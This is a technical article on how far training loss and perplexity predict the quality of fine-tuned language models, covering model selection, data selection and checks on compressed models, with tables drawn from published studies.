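Even a real advantage in loss may not lead to better answers. *LoRTA* (2024) introduced an adapter with far fewer trainable parameters than LoRA and tested several sizes on Alpaca. Loss improved steadily as the adapter grew, but MT-Bench scores did not, and the researchers suspected overfitting. The smaller adapters matched or beat LoRA on MT-Bench, so choosing the adapter with the lowest loss would have meant adding parameters for no clear benefit.

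### Different base models

When the base model changes too, loss can rank models correctly within each family and still fail across families. Suppose there are two families with three sizes each, all scored on the same answers:

| Model | Loss | Judged score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Family A, small | 0.90 | 45 |
| Family A, medium | 0.80 | 55 |
| Family A, large | 0.70 | 65 |
| Family B, small | 0.60 | 30 |
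| Family B, medium | 0.50 | 40 |
| Family B, large | 0.40 | 50 |

Within each family, the model with the lower loss always has the higher score, so the rank correlation between loss and score is −1. Across all six models it is 0.26, so a lower loss goes with slightly worse answers. Choosing the model with the lowest loss would select the large model from family B, which scores 50, over two better models from family A.

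Model family B can have lower loss than family A even if family A is better at carrying out requests. This can happen if family B was pretrained on a lot of text similar to the reference answers, and so predicts their wording well. The advantage lowers the loss of every model in family B by a similar amount, so it doesn't distort comparisons within a family.

O'Neill and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in nine base models, six from the Qwen3 family and three from Llama, before any fine-tuning. Within each family, models with lower loss scored better on all four datasets. Across both families, the correlation weakened to −0.35 because of the Llama models that had lower losses but gave worse answers.

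The tokenisers do not explain this, because Llama generally splits the answers into fewer tokens than Qwen, which by itself would raise Llama's loss per token. The correlation within the Llama family is weak evidence because it rests on only three models, but the mismatch between the families is hard to attribute to noise in one model's performance.

After fine-tuning, Qwen and Llama models of similar size reached similar losses. The comparison of 224 runs adjusted for differences between the models, so it doesn't show whether loss can rank a tuned Qwen against a tuned Llama. A team with 20 runs on each of three base models could therefore pick the two or three runs with the lowest loss on each base, then grade the answers of those six to nine models instead of all 60. The team would then not rely on loss to compare models with different bases, where it is weakest.

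The OpenAssistant team ran into a similar problem in April 2023 while fine-tuning Pythia and LLaMA models of various sizes. Models with higher evaluation loss tended to get higher scores for their answers from two of the team's reward models. The rank correlation between loss and score was 0.62 for the larger reward model and 0.26 for the smaller one. Token accuracy, the share of tokens a model predicted correctly, was no better a guide because it ranked the models almost exactly as loss did. The team's own ratings of the answers also suggested that token accuracy was not enough to judge a model.

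This is the closest evidence to OASST1 itself, but it is weak. The correlations match what a comparison of just eight models would produce, and with eight models a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.62 arises by chance more than one time in ten. The two reward models' scores were strongly correlated (0.88), but they could share a bias, for example toward longer answers. The team also varied the training data and found that the choice of base model mattered most. Pythia and LLaMA have different tokenisers, so their losses per token were not comparable. The figures are a good reason not to rank such a mixed group of models by loss, but they don't establish that a higher loss is a sign of quality.

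### Perplexity before fine-tuning

Developers also choose between base models by their perplexity on general text. This works reasonably well for models of very different sizes, since larger models usually have lower perplexity and perform better after fine-tuning. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) asked whether it still works when all the models are the same size.

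They continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter model in 50 different ways, changing the training objective, the mixture of sources or the filtering of the text. They then fine-tuned every version on three kinds of task: commonsense reasoning, answering questions using retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of versions, they checked whether the one with the lower perplexity before fine-tuning was also the better one afterwards.

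It was the better one in only 33% of pairs for commonsense reasoning, 38% for questions with documents and 35% for questions from memory, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The range of training objectives probably explains much of this. Some versions were trained to fill in short gaps in a text, which is a different skill from predicting the next token. They would tend to have worse ordinary perplexity, but this training may have prepared them better for the tasks. When Zeng and colleagues instead measured how well each version filled in gaps, the better one also won after fine-tuning in 61% to 70% of pairs. The models' performance when given a few worked examples of questions with retrieved documents, without any fine-tuning, predicted the winner in 70% to 77% of pairs.

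The study is good evidence that a lower perplexity at equal size does not guarantee a better result after fine-tuning, even when the models share a tokeniser and an architecture. But a developer can't count on doing better by choosing the base model with the highest perplexity, because the reversal may depend on this particular set of objectives. Most public base models are trained mainly to predict the next token, and perplexity might rank those better. The study also computed perplexity on general text rather than reference answers, and most of its tasks had short, checkable answers.

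Training losses are also hard to compare when the training data differs. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to use websites by imitating successful demonstrations from other models. Models trained on the demonstrations labelled Flash had a lower training loss than models trained on those labelled Pro, but did substantially worse on WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites. The two losses were averaged over different text, so the Flash loss may have been lower only because the Flash demonstrations were easier to predict.

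### Forecasting the result of reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning often only prepares a model for reinforcement learning, especially if the model is meant to solve mathematical problems. Developers want to know which fine-tuned model will be best after reinforcement learning, and it may not be the one that is best before it. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that held-out loss can help predict this.

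The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct on worked solutions from stronger models, varying the number of examples and epochs. They then trained each fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a problem and a program rewards the correct ones. Each run took up to five days. They repeated it at least four times for each fine-tuned model and kept the best average accuracy on seven mathematics tests. The whole study used more than a million hours of GPU time.

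They compared three ways to predict the final accuracy from the fine-tuned model alone. One was its accuracy at that point. Another was its loss on held-out solutions from the fine-tuning dataset. The last was the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts. To estimate this share, they had the model write n = 256 answers to each problem, counted the number c that were correct, and calculated

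chance of success in k attempts = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 4 of the 256 answers are correct, for instance, the model's accuracy on that problem is under 2%, but its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 69%.

The table shows the rank correlations between predicted and actual accuracy after reinforcement learning. Here a value close to 1 is good.

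| Prediction based on | Llama3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Success within 64 attempts | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Kang and colleagues also fitted each predictor on half of the models and tested it on the other half. Predictions based on loss explained 88% of the variation in final accuracy for Llama and 79% for Mistral, while predictions based on accuracy after fine-tuning explained 57% and 29%. The Mistral figures varied a lot with the choice of models for the test, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

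The advantage comes largely from models trained on the same examples many times. Their accuracy kept improving while their held-out loss rose, as with the reasoning models trained for many epochs. Those with a high loss then gained less from reinforcement learning. The researchers describe loss as a predictor of this gain, so their forecast presumably also uses the model's current accuracy. They recommend discarding any model that has both lower accuracy and higher loss than another candidate, which is safer than choosing by loss alone.

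Loss can contain information that accuracy misses. Suppose, for example, that a test has ten problems and each correct answer is a single token. Model P assigns a probability of 30% to the correct answer on every problem. Model Q assigns a probability of almost 100% to the correct answer on four problems and only 0.1% on the other six.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 30% | 40% |
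| Problems solved within 64 attempts | Almost 100% | 44% |
| Loss (nats) | 1.20 | 4.14 |

Model Q is more accurate now, but reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that the model writes, and model Q will almost never write one for six of the ten problems. Model P will write both right and wrong answers to all ten, so training can reinforce the right ones. Loss reflects this difference because it heavily penalises giving a correct answer a very low probability. According to the coverage account, this is also why loss should be useful before a stage that samples many answers.

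Success within 64 attempts measures this potential more directly, but the model must write at least 64 solutions per problem. Loss takes less compute, so it remains attractive for a first selection among many runs.

The forecast did not work for every model. The researchers left Qwen3-4B-Base out of the main comparison because its accuracy after reinforcement learning was about the same whatever fine-tuning it had received, so there was almost nothing to predict. The study also covered only mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. The result may not hold for an assistant trained on open-ended requests with a reward model, which can misjudge answers.

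Loss also became unusable when Kang and colleagues changed the fine-tuning data. In a second set of experiments, they kept the number of epochs fixed and trained on different selections of solutions, such as the shortest, the longest or a random sample. A model trained on short solutions may have a high loss on long ones simply because it has learned a different style, and they had no shared validation set that was fair to all the selections. Success within 64 attempts does not depend on matching any stored solution, and its rank correlation with final accuracy was 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral.

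## Using loss to judge training data

Developers also use loss to compare training datasets, in two ways. One is to train the same base model on each dataset, then rank the datasets by the tuned models' losses on a fixed set of reference answers, with the lowest loss ranked best. The other is to measure data perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a dataset's answers before training on them, and use it to forecast how much the model would gain from that training.

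Low data perplexity means that the model assigned high probability to the training answers before it was trained on them, so the answers may be easy to learn from or may add little.

### Grading 129 mixtures by loss

Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Mining*, used the first approach to find good examples in large datasets without having people read them. They drew 129 training sets of 1,000 examples from Alpaca, OpenAssistant's conversations, Stack Exchange answers and wikiHow articles, mixing the sources in random proportions. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B separately on each set for three epochs. They also had GPT-4 answer 80 instructions from the Self-Instruct test set, and graded each training set by its tuned model's loss on those answers.

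Training a model for every candidate dataset is expensive, so the researchers looked for a formula that would predict the loss from the data alone. They measured nine features of each mixture, including the length of its requests and answers, its perplexity and the variety of its vocabulary. Four other features made it into the final formula:

ln(loss) ≈ 0.0274 − 0.0078 R + 0.4421 U − 0.3212 N − 0.1520 C

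R is the average score from one of OpenAssistant's reward models. U, N and C are scores for understandability, naturalness and coherence from UniEval, an automatic text grader. One mixture had R = 2.929, U = 0.790, N = 0.755 and C = 0.959. The formula predicts a loss of 0.966 for this mixture, and the actual loss was 0.960.

The formula explains 52% of the variation in the logarithm of the loss, but the losses varied little. The published regression statistics imply that the 129 losses had a standard deviation of only about 0.012 nats and that the formula's typical error was about 0.008 nats.

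The individual weights are also hard to interpret. Taken literally, the formula implies that more understandable data produces a worse model. Cao and colleagues suggest that the grader scored translation tasks inaccurately. A simpler explanation is that understandability and naturalness were correlated across the mixtures, so the regression could not separate their effects. The weight for coherence was not statistically significant.

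### What the formula selected

The researchers then used the formula to rank individual examples in Dolly and in a 100,000-example sample of OpenOrca, neither of which they had used to fit it. GPT-3.5 wrote half the answers in the OpenOrca sample and GPT-4 wrote the other half. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on either the top-ranked examples or random ones, and measured its loss on GPT-4's answers to Self-Instruct prompts and to the opening questions of MT-Bench.

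| Training data | Examples | Loss on Self-Instruct | Loss on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOrca, top-ranked | 1,000 | 0.958 | 0.711 |
| OpenOrca, top-ranked | 2,532 | 0.973 | 0.699 |
| OpenOrca, top-ranked | 20,000 | 0.991 | 0.730 |
| OpenOrca, top-ranked | 90,000 | 1.014 | 0.735 |
| OpenOrca, random | 1,000 | 1.001 | 0.746 |
| OpenOrca, random | 20,000 | 0.991 | 0.751 |
| OpenOrca, random | 90,000 | 1.010 | 0.763 |
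| Dolly, top-ranked | 1,000 | 1.043 | 0.796 |
| Dolly, random | 1,000 | 1.041 | 0.822 |

Selection lowered the loss on both tests with 1,000 examples from OpenOrca, but only on MT-Bench with 1,000 from Dolly. It made almost no difference when the researchers trained with LoRA, with Self-Instruct losses of 1.0698 for selected data and 1.0700 for random data.

More data did not reliably lower the loss. Cao and colleagues report that the loss first fell as they added examples, began to rise at around 10,000, and eventually fell again. They compare this to double descent, in which a model's error falls, rises and falls again. The table does not show the second fall, since every loss was higher at 90,000 examples than at 20,000. Part of the rise is unsurprising for the top-ranked data, because each added example ranks lower than those before it. This does not apply to the random samples, but their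 losses changed by at most 0.02 nats from one size to the next.

An automatic search found that 2,532 examples gave the lowest loss on MT-Bench. Some of that set's advantage on MT-Bench may therefore be luck, and it did worse than 1,000 examples on Self-Instruct.

### GPT-4 as author and judge

A low loss on GPT-4's answers may only show that the training data resembles GPT-4's writing, not that the data is good, as the method assumes. Some of the study's own results support this reading. After training on 1,000 random GPT-4 answers from OpenOrca, LLaMA-2-7B had losses of 0.955 and 0.712, almost the same as after training on the 1,000 examples that the formula ranked highest in the mixed sample. Simply choosing GPT-4's answers would have worked as well as the formula, which may have succeeded on OpenOrca largely by favouring them.

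The results also depended on the test prompts. A model trained on 1,000 Alpaca examples had a lower loss on Self-Instruct than one trained on GPT-3.5's answers from OpenOrca (1.000 against 1.028), but a higher loss on MT-Bench (0.776 against 0.751). Alpaca was derived from Self-Instruct, which may explain its advantage on that test.

To support their use of loss, Cao and colleagues compared three existing models. The untuned LLaMA-2-7B had the highest loss and an MT-Bench score of 1.28. Vicuna had a lower loss and scored 6.17, and LLaMA-2-chat had the lowest loss and the best score, 6.27. Lower loss did go with higher scores, but three models is a very small sample, and one of them was plainly unable to act as an assistant. The model trained on 1,000 Alpaca examples also had a lower loss than LLaMA-2-chat on both tests. Meta had trained LLaMA-2-chat on more than 27,000 demonstrations and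 then on human preferences, so the Alpaca model is unlikely to be the better assistant.

The evidence from written answers also depends on GPT-4, which judged them. It rated the selected model's answers as good as or better than Vicuna's in 65% of cases. If GPT-4 rates answers similar to its own more highly, this result would be biased towards the selected model, whose training data was chosen to predict GPT-4's answers.

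The researchers also used four multiple-choice tests that GPT-4 did not grade. With 10,000 training examples, models averaged 58.65 on these tests if the examples were selected and 58.74 if they were random. With 40,000 examples, the averages were 59.25 for selected and 58.95 for random. Such tests mostly measure knowledge, so selection may still have improved the models' conversation. A better check would be to recompute the losses on answers written by people or by an unrelated model. If the datasets kept the same order, resemblance to GPT-4 could not be the whole explanation.

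### Data perplexity as a forecast

Cao and colleagues also noticed that mixtures with higher data perplexity tended to produce models with higher loss. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) tested whether data perplexity predicts results on tasks. They did 1,070 training runs, using ten datasets and 12 base models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their main comparison used 1,000 examples from each dataset and 12 tests. Ten of the tests had checkable answers, and the other two used a judge model.

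In many of the models and tests, datasets with lower perplexity under the base model produced larger gains. The gains correlated only modestly with the average length of the examples, and hardly at all (0.11) with the similarity between the training data and the test questions. Harada and colleagues suggest that a model makes better use of data it already "understands" because it has less to learn or unlearn.

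With only ten datasets, a few unusual ones can produce much of a correlation. Three of the ten were parts of FLAN, a collection built from older language tests, and training on them made most scores worse. Two of the three have very short examples, averaging 22 and 42 words, and short answers tend to have high perplexity per token. FLAN's terse style might therefore explain both its high perplexity and the worse scores.

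The study's "Alpaca" was the cleaned version, and GPT-4 probably wrote most of its answers. It improved the models more than LIMA did. This would be expected if models learn more easily from AI text, which is usually more predictable to them than human text.

### When perplexity picks the wrong answers

Training on different answers to the same questions is a cleaner test of familiarity than comparing datasets, which differ in their requests as well as their answers. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) used GPT-4o, a smaller version of it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer up to 1,000 questions per task in several styles. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on each set of answers and measured the models' accuracy. They found exceptions to an earlier claim by two of them that answers with lower perplexity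 make better training data.

| Model and task | Style of training answers | Accuracy | Perplexity | Self-aligned perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, school maths | Step by step | 62.7% | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| Mistral 7B, school maths | Claude's direct answers | 59.2% | 1.96 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, use of software tools | Step by step | 41.0% | 3.02 | 2.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, use of software tools | Claude's direct answers | 46.1% | 3.14 | 2.90 |

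In both cases, training on the answers with lower perplexity produced the less accurate model. One reason is that padding is easy to predict. On questions about everyday physical tasks, deliberately redundant answers had a perplexity of 4.5 under Mistral, compared with 6.3 for GPT-4o's direct answers. Mistral was unlikely to write in the redundant style itself, but once an answer had started that way, the rest was easy to predict.

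Self-aligned perplexity is a proposed alternative that takes the model's own style into account. The model first answers a small set of questions. To score a candidate answer to one of them, the program adds the model's answer to a different question to the prompt, with an instruction to follow its style, and then computes the candidate's perplexity as usual. A redundant answer should score worse because the example leads the model to assign more direct answers a higher probability.

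Ren and colleagues applied this to 50 questions per task and trained on the style with the lowest score. Average accuracy was 64.2%, compared with about 63.5% for the best single style and 63.0% for the average style. On tasks where extra training data clearly helped, the method predicted results only roughly, with an average rank correlation of 0.42 between predicted and actual results. Training a model on 100 examples of each style and testing it achieved at most 0.36, so the scoring method, which takes less compute, is still useful for narrowing down the options.

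### The instruction-following difficulty score

A training example can be hard to predict because the request is demanding or simply because the answer contains unusual words. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, tried to separate the two by computing the loss on each answer twice, once with the request in front of it and once without:

difficulty = (loss on the answer, given the request) / (loss on the answer alone)

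Suppose the losses for three examples are as follows.

| Request | Loss with the request | Loss without it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the punctuation in a sentence | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.13 |
| Write a story about a lighthouse | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.90 |
| Name a river, with an answer about tax | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.04 |

The first request contains nearly the whole answer, so the answer is very easy to predict. The second leaves most of the writing to the model. The third makes the answer slightly harder to predict, which suggests that the request and answer do not belong together. The method discards examples with scores above 1 and trains on the highest-scoring examples that remain.

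Li and colleagues first trained LLaMA-7B briefly on 1,000 varied Alpaca examples, so that it could follow simple requests, and used that model to score the whole dataset. They then trained a model on the top-scoring 5%. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 34.7%, compared with 26.5% for the original Alpaca model, which was trained on all the data. Three people also compared the two models' answers to 100 requests. By majority vote, the model trained on 5% won 49 times, lost 26 and tied 25.

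Models trained on the examples with the highest ordinary loss did clearly worse than the original Alpaca model, and models trained on those with the lowest difficulty scores did worst. Dividing by the loss on the answer alone therefore seems to matter.

However, the model trained on the selected data scored lower on MMLU, at 36.5% compared with 41.7% for the original. The high-scoring examples were mostly requests for stories, essays and explanations, while the low-scoring ones were requests for small edits to sentences. Some of the gain in win rate may therefore come from longer answers, although the human votes suggest that the judge model's preferences don't fully explain the improvement.

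A newer score replaces the ratio with a difference. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, find the most similar other request in the dataset, put it and its answer into the prompt as a worked example, and calculate

weakness = (loss with the worked example) − (loss without it)

A high score means the worked example did not improve the model's predictions or made them worse. The paper takes this as a sign that the model lacks the skill and would benefit from training. It can also mean that the dataset contains nothing similar, in which case choosing the example adds variety. LLaMA-2-7B trained on 520 Alpaca examples chosen this way had a win rate of 39.5%, compared with 27.8% for training on the full dataset, and its MMLU score did not fall. With 5% of the data, the win rate was 39.9%, compared with 36.8% when the difficulty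 score was used to choose examples.

These results favor difficult data, but they don't necessarily contradict Harada and colleagues, whose results favor familiar data. Harada and colleagues compared whole datasets by the loss on their answers, while the difficulty score ranks examples within one dataset by how little the request helps the model predict the answer. An example can do well on both measures if it asks for something substantial and the answer uses wording familiar to the model. The Alpaca experiment fits this explanation, because selecting examples by high ordinary loss failed there. To confirm it, researchers would have to vary the difficulty of the requests and the familiarity of the answers separately.

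### What happened with Alpaca, Alpaca-GPT4 and OASST1

The value of such forecasts depends on how well models trained on the data perform, which varies by test. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-13B separately on each of 12 datasets. The table shows their results, in per cent, for the untuned model and the models tuned on the three most relevant datasets.

| Test | Untuned | Alpaca | Alpaca-GPT4 | OASST1 |
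|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | – | 21.9 | 63.1 | 58.1 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 42.3 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 43.3 |
| School maths (GSM) | 14.5 | 9.5 | 16.5 | 15.0 |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 39.3 | 36.6 | 38.8 | 39.6 |
| Multilingual questions (TyDiQA) | 43.2 | 31.1 | 23.5 | 33.4 |
| Programming (Codex-Eval) | 28.6 | 29.9 | 36.6 | 31.9 |

Replacing Alpaca's answers with GPT-4's nearly tripled the AlpacaEval win rate. It also raised scores in knowledge, maths, reasoning and programming, but lowered the multilingual score from 31.1 to 23.5. The model tuned on OASST1 came close to the Alpaca-GPT4 model on AlpacaEval and did better on multilingual questions, but its multilingual score was still much lower than the untuned model's. The untuned model averaged 33.6 on the five tests other than AlpacaEval, higher than any of the three tuned models.

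The multilingual scores may exaggerate the damage. TyDiQA measures how closely the words of an answer match a short reference answer, so a correct answer in a full sentence loses points. Training on FLAN, whose answers average 31 tokens, raised the score to 47.2. Training on Dolly, whose answers average 91 tokens, also raised it, to 46.5, so length is not the only factor.

The win rates have the opposite weakness, because AlpacaEval tends to favour long answers. Ranking the three datasets by answer length only partly matches ranking them by win rate. OASST1 has longer answers than Alpaca-GPT4 but a lower win rate, so longer training examples alone cannot explain why GPT-4's answers did better than the volunteers'.

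Loss on GPT-4's English answers would probably have ranked Alpaca-GPT4 above Alpaca, as AlpacaEval did. It would not have shown the drop in performance on multilingual questions. A developer grading a dataset for users of several languages would need test answers in each language.

### The best model is not always the best teacher

GPT-4 was an obvious choice to answer Alpaca's instructions in 2023 because it was the strongest model available. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested whether stronger models write better training answers. They had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained five small base models on the answers. They scored each trained model by averaging its length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate with its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

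Larger teacher models were often worse than smaller ones from the same family. Models trained on answers from Gemma 2 9B were generally better than those trained on answers from Gemma 2 27B, and Llama 3.1 70B was a better teacher than Llama 3.1 405B. Small models also tended to learn more from teachers in their own family, which supports the idea that familiar answers are easier to learn from.

GPT-4 came last in a separate comparison of seven teacher models, which took some of its instructions from Alpaca-GPT4. A 4-billion-parameter Llama model scored 5.7 after training on GPT-4's answers, 14.9 after training on Gemma 2 9B's and 16.2 after training on Qwen2.5 72B's. Xu and colleagues suspect the judges disliked the shorter answers the model learned to write from GPT-4. GPT-4 also came last on the length-corrected half of the score, though the correction is incomplete.

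This is a serious problem for any method that grades training data by loss on GPT-4's answers. Such a method would very probably give the best grade to GPT-4's own answers, because they come from the same source as the references, even though training on them produced the worst assistant in this comparison.

The researchers also tested measures that need no training. The rank correlation between data perplexity and the final scores averaged only 0.43, and for one of the five base models it was close to zero. The difficulty score, computed with perplexities instead of losses, did much better at 0.84, and the best of three reward models reached 0.87. Xu and colleagues then combined that reward model's average score, r, with the base model's average loss on the answers, L:

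adjusted reward = r / (1 + 3L)

If two teachers both have a reward of 10 but the base model's losses on their answers are 0.5 and 0.8, the adjusted rewards are 4.0 and 2.9. The adjustment raised the average correlation to 0.89. The gain over the reward model alone is small, and the researchers could adjust the factor of 3, so this is weak evidence that loss adds much to a good reward model.

### How the recipe can change the winner

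All these comparisons assume that a dataset's results reflect the data and not the way the model was trained. Moon and colleagues challenged this using two datasets of 1,000 examples each, LIMA and the longest entries in Alpaca. They trained Llama-2-7B on each with 16 recipes, combining two learning rates, two learning-rate schedules, two batch sizes and two epoch counts. They used GPT-4o to compare the resulting models on three sets of prompts.

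Depending on the recipe, a researcher could have reported that the Alpaca examples were better (five recipes) or that LIMA was better (two others). Changing only the recipe also made a large difference. On 180 prompts, a model trained on LIMA with one recipe beat a model trained on LIMA with another by 146 wins to 27.

Moon and colleagues recommend comparing datasets under the best recipe found for each. In their tests, this was a learning rate of 0.00002 for 15 epochs. The Alpaca examples seemed to be better under this recipe, as the study that first selected them had reported. But of ten earlier papers that trained Llama-2-7B on 1,000 general examples, seven used only three epochs. With so little training, a dataset may look better because a model learns from it quickly, even if another would have produced a better assistant after more training.

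Instruction Mining has the same weakness. Three epochs over 1,000 examples in batches of 128 come to about 24 weight updates, so its 129 grades may partly measure how fast the models learned. One could retrain models on a few of the highest- and lowest-graded mixtures for 15 epochs to see whether their ranking holds. People or an unrelated judge model would have to compare the models' answers, because validation loss can be misleading after that many epochs.

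## Using loss to check that a modified model is still a good assistant

Developers often change a model that already works well as an assistant. They compress it to run on cheaper hardware, edit its weights to correct a fact, or train it further on a subject such as law, and each of these changes can damage its ordinary answers. They can quickly check for this by comparing the original and modified models' loss on the same everyday conversations. Both models usually have the same tokeniser and pretraining, which avoids the main problems with comparing loss between model families.

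### Checks with Alpaca data

No published study seems to use the change in loss on Alpaca-GPT4 or OASST1 for this check, though both datasets would be convenient. Studies of model compression and editing often measure perplexity on Wikipedia text instead. *NADS* (2026), which introduces a method for preventing forgetting, trained Llama 3.2 3B on Alpaca-GPT4 but tested the results with IFEval and ten tests of general ability.

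The closest examples use the original Alpaca dataset. In *QuAILoRA* (2024), a fine-tuned LLaMA-13B had a validation perplexity of 3.45 on Alpaca with 4-bit weights and 3.44 with 8-bit weights. The difference is 0.003 nats per token, so using 4-bit instead of 8-bit weights hardly affected how well the model predicted Alpaca's answers.

The check can also give false reassurance. In *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026), training TinyLlama-1.1B on Alpaca examples lowered its loss on held-out Alpaca answers from 1.94 to about 1.35 nats. But the tuned models did worse than the original on three multiple-choice tests, by 2 to 3 points on two and 6 to 7 points on the third. Learning to write like Alpaca lowers a model's loss on other Alpaca text even if the model gets worse in other ways. A team should therefore run the check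 on conversations unrelated to the data used to modify the model.

### Thirty-six compressed models

*CompressionBench* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, November 2026) measured both the loss and the written answers of many modified models. Six AI coding agents had eight hours per attempt to shrink each of three language models to two sizes. They mainly used quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and some also removed parts of the model.

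The researchers had each original model continue the openings of 256 documents for 1,536 tokens each, about 393,000 tokens in all. They then computed the loss of that model and its compressed version on the continuations. Because the original model wrote the text, the compressed model's extra loss on it estimates the divergence between the two models, unlike extra loss on Alpaca-GPT4's answers.

Each model also answered 150 questions, 50 each on school maths, programming and trivia. A compressed model had to keep at least 80% of the original's accuracy. Of the 36 models, 29 passed every check, six failed on accuracy, and one ran out of time while writing its answers.

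The table shows the original Qwen3.8 27B and six compressed versions. GPTQ is a standard quantisation method, which the researchers applied uniformly for comparison.

| Version | Size limit | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 3.221 | – | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5's | 12 GiB | 3.253 | 0.010 | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5's | 8 GiB | 3.370 | 0.045 | 66.0% |
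| GLM 5.3's | 12 GiB | 3.383 | 0.049 | 80.7% |
| GPTQ | 12 GiB | 3.546 | 0.096 | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's | 8 GiB | 4.283 | 0.285 | 61.3% |
| GPTQ | 8 GiB | 7.480 | 0.843 | 4.7% |

The worst version is obvious from its loss, but loss is a poor guide to the versions in the middle of the table. DeepSeek's version had a rise in loss about three times as large as the larger GPTQ version's, but answered 15 percentage points more of the questions correctly. Opus's and GLM's versions had almost the same loss, but their accuracies also differed by 15 points. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points, so the apparent improvements over the original may be chance. The 15-point gaps are harder to attribute to chance, although these pairs are among the most striking of the many that could be compared.

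Three successive versions from Sonnet's search had perplexities of 3.2572, 3.2531 and 3.2525, and answered 111, 104 and 115 of the 150 questions correctly. The loss fell by less than 0.002 nats from the first version to the third. Average loss can also fall when some abilities improve and others get worse. While Opus was lowering the perplexity of its 8 GiB version, accuracy on school maths fell from 88% to 72% and scores on programming and trivia rose.

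### What a large rise catches

A large rise in loss is good evidence that the weights are broken. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that editing GPT-2 XL with ROME, a method that changes a single fact by altering the weights of one layer, raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5. This is a rise in loss of 0.92 nats per token. In extreme cases, edited models collapse and their perplexity exceeds one million, which is worse than the 50,257 that GPT-2 would score if it gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability.

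Faulty code can raise the loss as well. When one agent in *CompressionBench* compressed a Nemotron model, an indexing error left perplexity 11% above the original's, and fixing the error reduced the gap to 4.5%. The 11% increase could easily have looked like a normal effect of compression. The agent found the error by computing the same token probabilities in two ways that should have given the same result.

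The check should also show if the model has lost the chat format, as long as the program scores the end marker. If further training on plain documents cut the marker's probability from 90% to 1%, the marker's loss would rise by 4.5 nats. This would add only 0.028 nats per token to an Alpaca-GPT4 answer of average length, but it would be easy to detect because it would recur in nearly every answer.

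Instruction following can fail long before the loss rises much. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, removing some of its internal units. At 30% pruning, its score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41. Knowledge and reasoning declined more gradually, and language modelling, measured partly by perplexity, declined last.

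The researchers also counted repetitive answers to school maths problems, which rose from 0.3% of answers before pruning to 27% at 50% pruning. One pruned model added a long string of threes to an age of 30 and gave the total as 9. The loss does not reveal such loops because it is computed with teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token from the reference text rather than from its own output. The researchers repaired some of their pruned models by training them on Alpaca prompts, so Alpaca loss would not have been a neutral check of the repair.

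Researchers have questioned perplexity as a test of compressed assistants since at least *Compressing LLMs* (2023). According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), some pruned models in that earlier work lost over 97% of their accuracy on a test of factual questions while their perplexity stayed reasonable.

### One bad answer in 200

Even severe failures barely affect the average loss if they are rare. Suppose a modification ruins the model's answers to 1 prompt in 200, and the loss on the reference answers to those prompts rises from 1.0 to 2.0 nats per token while the other losses stay the same. If all the reference answers are equally long, the average rises by 0.005 nats per token. A slight improvement in predicting common phrases elsewhere could cancel this out.

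Random variation can also hide the rise. If a team scored the two models on different sets of 1,000 answers, and the standard deviation were 0.5 nats as assumed earlier, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 0.022 nats, more than four times the rise.

Using the same examples for both models removes most of this noise. If s is the standard deviation between answers, r is the correlation between the two models' losses and n is the number of examples, then

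standard error of the difference = s × √(2(1 − r) / n)

With the figures above, the standard error is 0.022 for r = 0, 0.007 for r = 0.9 and 0.002 for r = 0.99. A lightly modified model should have a correlation close to 1 with the original. But even at r = 0.99, a rise in loss of 0.005 is only about twice the standard error.

The differences for individual answers are much more informative. At a correlation of 0.99, the loss on a typical answer changes by about 0.07 nats, so an answer whose loss rises by a full nat is easy to find by sorting the answers by their change in loss. Someone can then read what the modified model writes for that prompt. A sample of 1,000 would contain about five such prompts, but a sample of 200 would have a 37% chance of containing none.

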